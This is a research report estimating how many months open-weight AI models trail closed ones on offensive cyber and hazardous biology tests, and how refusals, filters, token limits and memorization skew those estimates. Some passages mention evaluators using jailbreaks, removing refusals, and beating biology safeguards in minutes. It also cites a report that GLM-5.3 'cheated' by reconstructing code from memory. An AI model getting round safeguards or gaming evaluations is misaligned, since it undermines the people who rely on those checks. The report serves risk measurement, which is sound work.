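CAISI avoided most of this problem for the three closed models whose outer filters it switched off in July 2026. But the assessment mentions switching off filters only for those three, and its chart of overall capability uses 35 models. If CAISI tested some of the older closed models with their public filters on, the American line would be slightly too steep, because the older points would be too low and the newer ones about right. The error is probably small, since the older services seem to have refused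 less.

### How points become months

Lag estimates convert a gap in ability into time by dividing it by the speed of the trend:

months = 12 × (gap in points) / (points gained per year).

Suppose that frontier models gain 400 points a year, a figure invented for illustration. A closed model that would have scored 50% on a test but refuses 30% of it loses 108 points, which equals 12 × 108 / 400, or about 3.2 months of progress. The model would appear about three months less advanced than it is, and an open-weight model that refuses nothing would appear about three months closer to it.

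The same refusal rate sets a stronger model back by more months on the trend line. A model that would have solved 10% of the test without refusals loses about 2 months, while one that would have solved 90% loses 8.7. Version 4 of the invented series would have scored 80% without refusals but scored 32%, a loss of 372 points, or about 11 months. Even a three-month error is large compared with the lags being measured, which UK AISI put at 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

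The conversion from points to months depends heavily on the slope of the trend line. A gap of 108 points equals 6.5 months at 200 points a year and 1.6 months at 800. Refusals can distort the slope too. If stricter filters flatten the measured trend of closed models from 400 to 200 points a year, each point of the gap equals twice as many months. Because refusals also reduce the closed models' apparent lead in points, it is hard to say in advance whether they will make the lead in months look longer or shorter.

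### UK AISI's cyber time horizons

Some trends track a model's time horizon, which is the length of the longest tasks it can complete at a fixed success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the time horizon on the institute's narrow cyber tasks has been doubling every few months. AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025, and in February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI says it is unclear whether their results reflect a new, faster trend.

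Time horizons are unusually sensitive to refusals because they depend on the task length at which the success rate crosses a threshold. Suppose that the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, and that a model refuses 30% of tasks of every length. To score 50% overall, it must solve 71% of the tasks it attempts, which means odds of 2.5 instead of 1. It reaches those odds only on tasks 40% as long as its true horizon, so its measured horizon is 60% too short. If horizons double every 4.7 months, that is a loss of about 6 months of progress.

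A stricter threshold makes the effect larger. At an 80% threshold, a refusal rate of only 10% halves the horizon, and a refusal rate above 20% leaves no horizon, since the model can't score 80% at any task length.

It therefore matters whether AISI tested its models with safeguards on or off. The results rule out frequent refusals only for the newest models. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly 100% of the longest tasks in the suite. Since a score can't exceed the share of tasks attempted, neither model can have refused more than a few of those tasks. Either the safeguards were off or they rarely blocked this kind of work.

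The success rates of earlier models can't rule out refusals in the same way, because a model that scores 40% may have refused up to 60% of the tasks. If AISI tested older models through filtered public services and newer ones with the filters off, the change in access would account for part of the measured acceleration. If filters rarely affected the older models, the acceleration is real. Filters that tightened over time could not have produced it alone, because they would slow the measured trend.

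The acceleration has some outside support. AISI noted that its estimates are consistent with those of METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons mostly on software tasks. Ordinary programming triggers cyber filters much less often than simulated attacks do, so refusals are unlikely to have affected both series in the same way.

The size of the latest jump is less certain than its existence. AISI limited each task to 2.5 million tokens, so a run that hits the limit fails even if the model would have finished with more. Removing the limit would push success rates so high that AISI could no longer calculate time horizons reliably. The suite has too few long tasks left to measure how far the newest models have moved beyond it.

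## Estimates of how far open models trail in cyber

There are two ways to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber. The safeguards-off gap compares the models after providers have switched off their filters, so it approximates the difference in latent capability. It gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have before a skill that only closed models have today appears in a model anyone can download. The as-deployed gap compares the public versions.

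AISI and CAISI have published estimates intended to measure the safeguards-off gap, although neither institute gives the settings for every closed model it used. Saebo and colleagues measured the as-deployed gap in *CyberDualEval* and found the open-weight models ahead. Developers' tables and an index from the research group Epoch AI use benchmarks with different set-ups, so their figures may mix the two gaps.

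### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

In July 2026, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it considered candidates for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when they were released. Its headline gives a range because the two kinds of test it used produced different results.

The narrow tasks are 70 problems in vulnerability research, web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need: 18 suit someone technical who knows little about security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert. Each model got five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

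GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels. Those models came out in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June, so the lag is about four months. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which is five months older. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, AISI's chart puts GLM-5.2 4.3 months behind and V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Since OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, V4-Pro's lag would be between five and eight months.

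The other test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent has to link many steps into one attack. The range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

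On the range, V4-Pro finished below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. V4-Pro must therefore trail the frontier by more than seven months on the range, so the headline figure of 4 to 7 months applies to GLM-5.2 on both tests but to V4-Pro only on the narrow tasks. AISI treats range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and because a model may stall either for lack of hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going.

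A lag measured on release day is also the shortest that defenders will see, because it grows until a better open-weight model comes out. If V4-Pro was the best open-weight model just before GLM-5.2 came out, open-weight models were then nearly seven months behind on the narrow tasks, since V4-Pro only matched Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 cut the lag to about four months.

Refusals hardly affected the open-weight scores. V4-Pro occasionally refused narrow tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but a few retries got past these refusals. AISI doesn't say whether it also retried tasks that closed models refused, or whether it ran those models with their outer filters off.

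There is indirect evidence that the filters were off for the newest closed models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 both nearly completed The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack, with GPT-5.6 Sol getting furthest. A filter as strict as the one on GPT-5.6 Sol's public version would be unlikely to let it get that far.

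The estimated lag, however, depends on the scores of the older models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched. If Opus 4.6 ran with its public filter and lost some tasks to refusals, its ability was higher than its score, and GLM-5.2 belongs somewhere between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The lag on the narrow tasks would then be between four and seven months, unless Opus 4.5 also lost tasks to refusals.

### CAISI's estimates

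CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. The best American model solved over 20% more cyber and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model, but the announcement did not estimate the lag in months. In a table CAISI published that December, GPT-5 solved 73.5% of Cybench and 65.6% of CVE-Bench, while DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40.0% and 36.7%.

The size of that gap depends on the American model. Anthropic's Opus 4 beat V3.1 by 30 points on CVE-Bench but by only 7 on Cybench. Refusals on Cybench or a difference in skills could produce this pattern.

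In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI reported a lag of about eight months. This is not a cyber-specific estimate, because it gives equal weight to five subjects: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On CAISI's IRT scale, V4 Pro scored 800, about the level of GPT-5, which was eight months older. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

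If GPT-5 was at about 800 points, these scores imply that the best American models gained 460 points in the eight months up to GPT-5.5, or about 57 points a month. The margin of error on V4 Pro's score is 28 points, about half a month of progress at that rate. The choice of benchmarks affects the estimated lag much more than statistical noise does.

Cyber contributed little to CAISI's eight-month estimate. CAISI lists only one cyber score for V4 Pro, an estimated 32% on a set of hacking challenges. GPT-5.4 mini also scored 32%, Opus 4.6 46% and GPT-5.5 71%. AISI's estimate that V4 Pro trails by five months on narrow cyber tasks therefore doesn't contradict CAISI's estimate.

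The May evaluation doesn't describe safeguard settings, but its GPT-5.5 scores match those in CAISI's July assessment, to within rounding, on all eight benchmarks that appear in both tables. CAISI ran the July tests of GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards off. The simplest explanation is that both tables report the same runs, so these safeguards were probably off in May too.

The July assessment of GLM-5.2 has a separate cyber estimate. CAISI fitted an ability scale to cyber benchmarks alone and found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of about four months. Across all subjects, GLM-5.2 was closest to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The two newer cyber benchmarks gave these results:

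| Model | ExploitBench (share of intermediate capabilities reached) | CTF-Archive (share of 285 hacking challenges solved) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | no score | 32% (estimated) |
| Opus 4.6 | no score | 46% (from the May evaluation) |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI tested three closed models, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with system-level safeguards off. It doesn't give the safeguard setting for Opus 4.6 in the capability tests, even though that model determines the four-month lag. AISI's estimate has the same weakness. In both cases, refusals by Opus 4.6 would make GLM-5.2 look closer to the frontier than it is.

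Still, the two institutes reached the same match using mostly different tasks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the AI security company Irregular, reaches a similar conclusion, putting the model in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with lower reliability. GLM-5.2 solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, on which the three closed models did better. This fits AISI's finding that the lag is longer on the network range than on the narrow tasks.

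### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were public. The hosting arrangement limited them to a few tests, and they call the results preliminary (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The American closed models ran with system-level safeguards off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive work, so refusals don't explain its low scores.

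| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full exploits on 41 vulnerabilities | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American ExploitBench average and GLM-5.2's zero come from the charts as described in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A full exploit here means running code of the attacker's choice on the target. Kimi K3 finished the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven.

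Kimi K3 produced no full exploits in 41 tasks. Its true rate could still be as high as about 7%, but that is far below the leading models' 49%.

The assessment does not estimate the lag in months. Kimi K3's overall cyber ability has a wide confidence interval because the institutes estimated it from ExploitBench alone, while they scored every other model on a larger and more varied set of tasks. A model that is particularly bad at attacking browsers would look weak at cyber overall if scored this way.

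Comparing Kimi K3 with the closed models in CAISI's earlier table is also risky. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the July 8 assessment, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. The institutes don't explain the difference, which is a little large to be chance. Kimi K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 comes from a single set of tests and is probably real. Its 6-point gap behind Opus 4.8 comes from comparing scores in two different reports, and a change in set-up could account for a good part of it.

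The Decoder suggests that closed models' refusals may have contributed to Kimi K3's weakness in cyber. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so those answers would contain little about exploits, and the model would learn general programming better than hacking. The accusation is unproven, and the explanation is The Decoder's conjecture. If the explanation is right, stricter filters on closed models would lower their as-deployed scores and also slow their open-weight competitors.

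### What Z.ai claims for GLM-5.3, and what others found

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and in the company's own results, how far the model trails depends heavily on the benchmark. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai reported 84.5% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. CyberGym alone would suggest that no lag remains, but the top three scores are within a point of each other, so the benchmark probably no longer separates the strongest models.

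Axios named Fable 5 as the Anthropic model in the same comparison. The difference matters because a benchmark of attacks would trigger Fable 5's extra safeguards. The 78.0% in Z.ai's table is close to the 76% that the two institutes measured for the leading American models with filters off, so refusals probably did not lower the closed model's ExploitBench score much. Z.ai's admission that it trails on this benchmark therefore looks fair.

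Several independent tests support Z.ai's claim of a large improvement over GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's 54.4% on ExploitBench is also more than twice either score CAISI measured for GLM-5.2.

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits on its own. Kumari (2026) gives the numbers in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. The difference is 1.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.3, so the two models are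 effectively tied. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so the lag on this measure is about four months.

Anthropic has commercial reasons to overstate or understate the gap. It sells closed models, so it benefits if they look superior, but it also argues that releasing models like GLM-5.3 without strong safeguards is dangerous, which is more convincing if GLM-5.3 is highly capable. Its result roughly agrees with CAISI's. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US government estimates that GLM-5.3 lags by around four months.

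The lag is again longer for longer attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes Irregular's test of the model on 13 multi-stage scenarios. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but the tests were not identical, according to The Straits Times.

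### Why the published lags disagree

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index and found a longer lag than the US government did. Epoch AI built this index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can construct exploits. Other estimates cover different models or subjects:

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag | Tests |
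|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months | 70 narrow cyber tasks |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months | Cyber ranges |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months | Cyber benchmarks |
| US government, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months | Cyber |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI's cyber index |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months | All subjects |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | All subjects |
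| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI's general index |

Part of the disagreement over GLM-5.3 may come from the uneven progress of the closed frontier. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber index, so scores jumped sharply between the best closed models of February 2026 and those of April. Suppose an open-weight model released in August scores just below Mythos Preview. An analyst who matches it to the closed model with the closest score will pick Mythos Preview and report a lag of four months, while one who matches it to the last closed frontier model that scored no higher will pick a February model and report six.

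When the frontier jumps, a model that trails by only a few months can also be much less skilled. Mythos Preview produced 56 full exploits in 410 attempts, or about 5 or 6 per pass through the 41 vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 produced 50, or about 5 per pass. The leading American models in the joint assessment averaged 20. If the two tests define a full exploit in the same way, GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of four months earlier but produced only a quarter as many exploits as the newest closed models.

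CAISI's 8-month estimate for V4 Pro has drawn the most obvious challenges. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. Epoch AI's general index gives a lag half as long as CAISI's, although it averages over several models and months. CAISI may also have had a motive to overstate the lag, because it belongs to the US Department of Commerce. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates.

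PortBench, a test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, is private, so outsiders can't check its questions or scoring. The method weights five subjects equally, and a different weighting would give a different estimate of the lag in months. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 points on PortBench and 33 on a test of abstract reasoning, but by only 6 on graduate-level science questions.

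CAISI has reasonable answers to most of these criticisms. It committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the low scores elsewhere. Private tests also have an advantage, because developers can't train on them, deliberately or by accident. The eight-month figure is a defensible summary of how far V4 Pro trails in general ability, but a poor one to cite for cyber, where the same institute later found a four-month lag for a newer model.

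### What could still distort the safeguards-off gap

CAISI kept model-level safeguards on for every model, so refusals that closed models learned in training could still make the lag look shorter. The newest models averaged 76% on ExploitBench, so refusals can't have lowered their average by more than 24 points. Refusals could have had a larger effect on Opus 4.6, which solved 46% of CAISI's hacking challenges and could in principle have refused up to 54% of them.

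Neither institute reports removing the refusal training from the open-weight models. Removing it would have made little difference for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which showed no sign of refusing hands-on attack work.

Agent software probably biases the comparison against open-weight models. AISI did not tune its set-up to them and thinks it slightly underestimated their maximum capability. CAISI used one general-purpose agent program for nearly all its tests, with the developers' recommended settings. Better software can add 15 points to a score, as the earlier comparison of GLM-5.1 in two agent programs showed. Closed models would gain from tuning too, so the bias depends on how much more open-weight models would gain, and nobody has published an estimate of that.

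Token budgets can matter even more. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research measured cyber time horizons on 291 tasks and found open models about 5.7 months behind. When Lyptus raised the token budget from 2 million to 10 million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Horizons were doubling every 5.7 months, so that increase equals about ten months of progress, more than the whole lag. If a tight budget holds one model back more than another, the measured lag between them could easily be off by months.

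AISI checked for this problem by repeating its comparison on all 96 of its narrow tasks with 50 million tokens per task, twenty times the original limit. The open-weight models still matched the same closed ones, which makes AISI's narrow-task lag one of the more trustworthy estimates. CAISI didn't report a similar check for its limits of 1 million weighted tokens per hacking challenge and 300 messages per ExploitBench task.

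Comparisons at equal token budgets also leave out price differences. At the prices in AISI's post, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could buy about 185 million tokens from GLM-5.2 or 7 billion from V4-Pro. Equal spending on each model would probably show a shorter lag, if the cheaper models can use the extra tokens. GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 suggests that extra tokens help only up to a point.

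Training dates probably make the lag look too short. A lag estimate compares a new open-weight model with an older closed one, so the open-weight model may have trained on several more months of published vulnerability reports and solutions. Such exposure might explain why, in CAISI's software tests, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.6 by 4 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified but by 18 on the private PortBench. The hacking challenges and ExploitBench are also public, so exposure could affect those scores too.

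Irregular found direct signs of memorization in GLM-5.3. It asked the model to find flaws planted in open-source code, and code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some of these runs, the remembered code only confirmed a flaw the model had already found. Help Net Security reports that Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memorization raises scores for both open and closed models, and its net effect on the lag is unclear.

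Leftover refusals and later training data make open-weight models look closer to the frontier, while generic agent software and equal token limits make them look further behind. No one has published the size of these effects for the models used to estimate the lag, so the evidence doesn't support treating the four-month estimate as accurate to within a few weeks. A lag of roughly four to seven months is better supported, because government institutes, Epoch AI and Lyptus all got estimates in that range using different tasks.

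### Why open models lead as deployed and trail with safeguards off

GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example of a model that ranks ahead of open models on one test and behind them on another. It got further than any other model through AISI's simulated network attack, but its public version ranked below every open-weight model on the risky requests in *CyberDualEval* because the service refused them all.

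As-deployed comparisons also favour open-weight models because they leave out closed models that are not sold to the public. A safeguards-off comparison measures GLM-5.3 against the restricted Mythos Preview, but an as-deployed one must use Anthropic's public models with their filters on.

The as-deployed lead of open-weight models also depends on task difficulty. They are skilled enough to complete more than half of the checkable risky tasks in *CyberDualEval*. But on the hardest level of ExploitBench, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 completed 0 of 41 vulnerabilities, so they would have no lead there even over a closed service that blocked every request.

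A test by the Israeli company A Security shows a milder version of the same pattern. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the company ran two open-weight models and five commercial closed ones inside its own attack software, against web applications with planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM 5.3, the other open-weight model, and the closed Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run. None of the other closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, did better than 86%.

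Because the company built the applications for this test, no model could have seen them in training. But each application had 14 flaws, and the percentages correspond to 13 and 12 of 14, so the top places may differ by one flaw. The article gives no refusal counts, and any closed model that declined some of the work would have missed flaws it might otherwise have found. The result therefore indicates what a buyer gets from each service but is only weak evidence of the models' skill.

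## Estimates of how far open models trail in biology and chemistry

In cyber, AISI and CAISI both tested open-weight models alongside closed ones and found lags of roughly four to seven months. There is much less evidence on hazardous biology. The most direct comparison dates from August 2025, and most newer estimates of the lag come from tests of general ability.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the lead of closed models over open ones at around four months. SecureBio is a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, but the paper gives no method, list of models or account of refusals for this estimate, so outsiders can't judge it. The estimate equals the average lag on Epoch AI's general index and may be a general figure applied to biology.

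AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, based on outside data up to the third quarter of 2025. Open models took about four months to match closed ones on Artificial Analysis' index, and at most eight on METR's time horizons. AISI suggests that the gap may differ between the two because the makers of open models optimise more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

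Refusals probably have little effect on these general lags, because most of the questions are harmless. But the lag in biology may differ from the general one, as it did in cyber, where CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind, compared with six months overall. AISI has its own biology and chemistry tests, but its published charts track the best score so far and don't separate open models from closed ones.

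CAISI's July tests are a partial check, since they include general science and CAISI ran three closed models with their outer filters off. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, CAISI measured 74.5% for GLM-5.2, 79.0% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so GLM-5.2's gap to GPT-5.5 could be due to chance, and its gap to Mythos Preview is only about twice the standard error of the difference. Filters probably don't explain why the gap is small. But a model can be good at olympiad biology without knowing how to work with a dangerous pathogen.

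### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss with refusals removed

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers estimated how capable malicious users could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the model's refusals, trained it further in biology and let it browse the web. They compared this version with OpenAI's closed o3 and three open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

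The study used an internal version of o3 that doesn't refuse, but tested the three Chinese models as released, using jailbreaks and resampling to get answers where they refused. The table gives the results relative to the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

| Test | What it covers | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | 1 point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
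| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failed experiments from unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 PhD biologists | Lower | Significantly higher than all three |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | Virology, molecular biology, human pathogens and rare expert knowledge | 22% on the virology test | Similar | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

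Refusals mattered on only one of the four in-house tests, Gryphon Free Response, where the released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it always refused. The fine-tuned version exceeded the expert baseline of 20%. Anyone who tested only the released model and counted refusals as failures would have concluded that it had no ability in a subject where the fine-tuned version outscored experts. Added training and browsing also contributed to the gain, so refusals don't explain all of it.

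The comparison with o3 is the most reliable, because neither model could lose points by refusing. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so a rough tie on the SecureBio tests implies a lag of about four months. On the in-house tests, gpt-oss scored below o3 on three of the four, which implies a slightly longer lag. Wallace and colleagues expect most differences in set-up to have favoured gpt-oss, which would make the true lag longer still. In skill, gpt-oss was also probably further behind the newest closed model than it was behind o3. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology, meaning that it might give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

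*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 points below o3 on tacit knowledge, whereas Wallace and colleagues found that it scored one point above o3. The two figures are probably for different versions of gpt-oss. Some of the tests have confidence intervals several points wide, so either result is best treated as a tie.

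The lead of gpt-oss over the other open-weight models is less reliable. Those models received no extra biology training and mostly had no browsing tools, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge underestimating the models' worst case. Jailbreaks may also have lowered their scores on Gryphon Free Response, since CAISI found that public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. The ties are more informative, because a model that matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss without the same training and tools is probably at least as capable on that test.

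OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data, cutting several biology datasets by about half. If such a filter works, the model learns less, and its low score reflects a real lack of capability that removing refusals won't reverse. To check whether the filter had worked, the researchers removed refusals from both gpt-oss and the closed o4-mini, whose training data had not been cut in this way, and compared them. The two scored about the same on biology, so the filter had no large effect.

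OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group used the results to decide whether to publish the weights. It concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in biology and chemistry, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

These results are more than a year old, and developers have since released much stronger open and closed models. The open ones include DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and OpenAI has gone from o3 to GPT-6 Astra. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers SecureBio's biology tests of Reflection's new open-weight model and 12 others, but it includes no closed models, so it doesn't estimate the gap.

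### Why switching off the filters is not enough

In cyber tests, nearly all refusals by closed models come from the providers' filters, so evaluators can remove most of the distortion by switching the filters off. In biology, refusals trained into the models can still block the tests.

SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show this most clearly because they included two versions of the model. The launch candidate had OpenAI's biology filters turned off but kept its trained refusals, while the "railfree" variant had neither. On a task about getting past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the railfree variant the highest score of any model to date. The launch candidate refused the task outright. The institutes' cyber method, which turns off outer filters but leaves trained refusals in place, would therefore have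 missed the railfree variant's score.

Refusals probably distort comparisons in biology more than in cyber. A biology question usually names its subject in a single message, so a filter can block it before the model does any work. Much of the work in a cyber task looks like ordinary programming, although some services now block that too. AISI also describes biological misuse as one of the most heavily defended domains. Its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading system's biology safeguards but more than 7 hours to defeat those of another system released six months later.

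The strongest models also tend to have the strictest safeguards. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 hazardous or dual-use biology questions. Eight versions of Claude Opus and Sonnet refused more than 90% of them, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%. Anthropic's models were also more likely than other developers' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. They may therefore lose more points to refusals on knowledge tests, whose questions open-weight models mostly answer.

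Refusals can distort scores even on multiple-choice tests. When SecureBio ran its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test on a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, only two models had scored higher than it did on the questions they answered. Claude Opus 4 had refused over 90% of the test, and GPT-5.4 had refused 35%. Opus 4's score is therefore based on less than a tenth of the questions, which may have been easier than the rest.

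The way refusals are scored can reverse the ranking of two models. On World Class Bio, a test of rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% and the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% after SecureBio corrected for refusals. GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the test and GPT-5.5 refused 4.9%. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4 falls to about 48%, while GPT-5.5 stays above 50%.

Partial answers make open-ended biology tests harder to score than cyber tests. A cyber test can usually check whether the model found a flag or built a working attack, so a vague answer fails. Biology tests of this kind rely on rubrics, and a model can decline a request but still give some of the answer. On one task in ABLE, a test of protein-design work, the pre-release GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run but still earned points because the "alternative" it then offered met many of the original task's criteria. SecureBio's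 corrected score excludes every run that contains a refusal, so this task had no corrected score. The raw score includes credit for work the model had said it wouldn't do, and neither scoring method measures the model's latent capability.

### Compliance tests and accuracy tests

CAISI's biology test scores only whether a model provides what the user asked for and how detailed the answer is. It doesn't check whether the answer is right, so it doesn't measure a capability gap.

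*BioTIER* is also a compliance test. Other language models judged whether each response contained the specific information the user requested. Responses that were incomplete or included warnings still counted as answers, while generic responses counted as refusals. Marshall and colleagues say they did not score accuracy or completeness.

The test does show a large difference in access. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the hazardous and dual-use questions, while the strictest open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1% and GLM-5.2 refused 33.4%. The open-weight DeepSeek V3.1 refused 5.6% and usually answered 379 of the 398 questions, but the test can't measure how many of those answers would have helped anyone. Several older closed models also refused few questions, so openness doesn't explain the whole difference.

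These access figures can change within weeks. In July 2026, Marshall and colleagues retested four closed models they had first tested in May. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and nearly all of its refusals in July came from the provider's filter, which had blocked nothing in May. GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3%.

Tests of how often models comply with harmful prompts also need to use the same safeguard settings for each model. SecureBio found that the pre-release GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, but it drew no conclusion because GPT-5.4 had its filters on and GPT-5.5 did not.

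Both kinds of test are useful for assessing risk, since an answer has to be both available and correct to be dangerous. But only an accuracy test with refusals removed from both models can support a claim about how far open-weight models trail in skill. Wallace and colleagues' comparison of gpt-oss with o3 meets that standard. SecureBio's railfree result for GPT-5.6 Sol covers only the closed model, so measuring a gap would require a matching test of a recent open-weight model.

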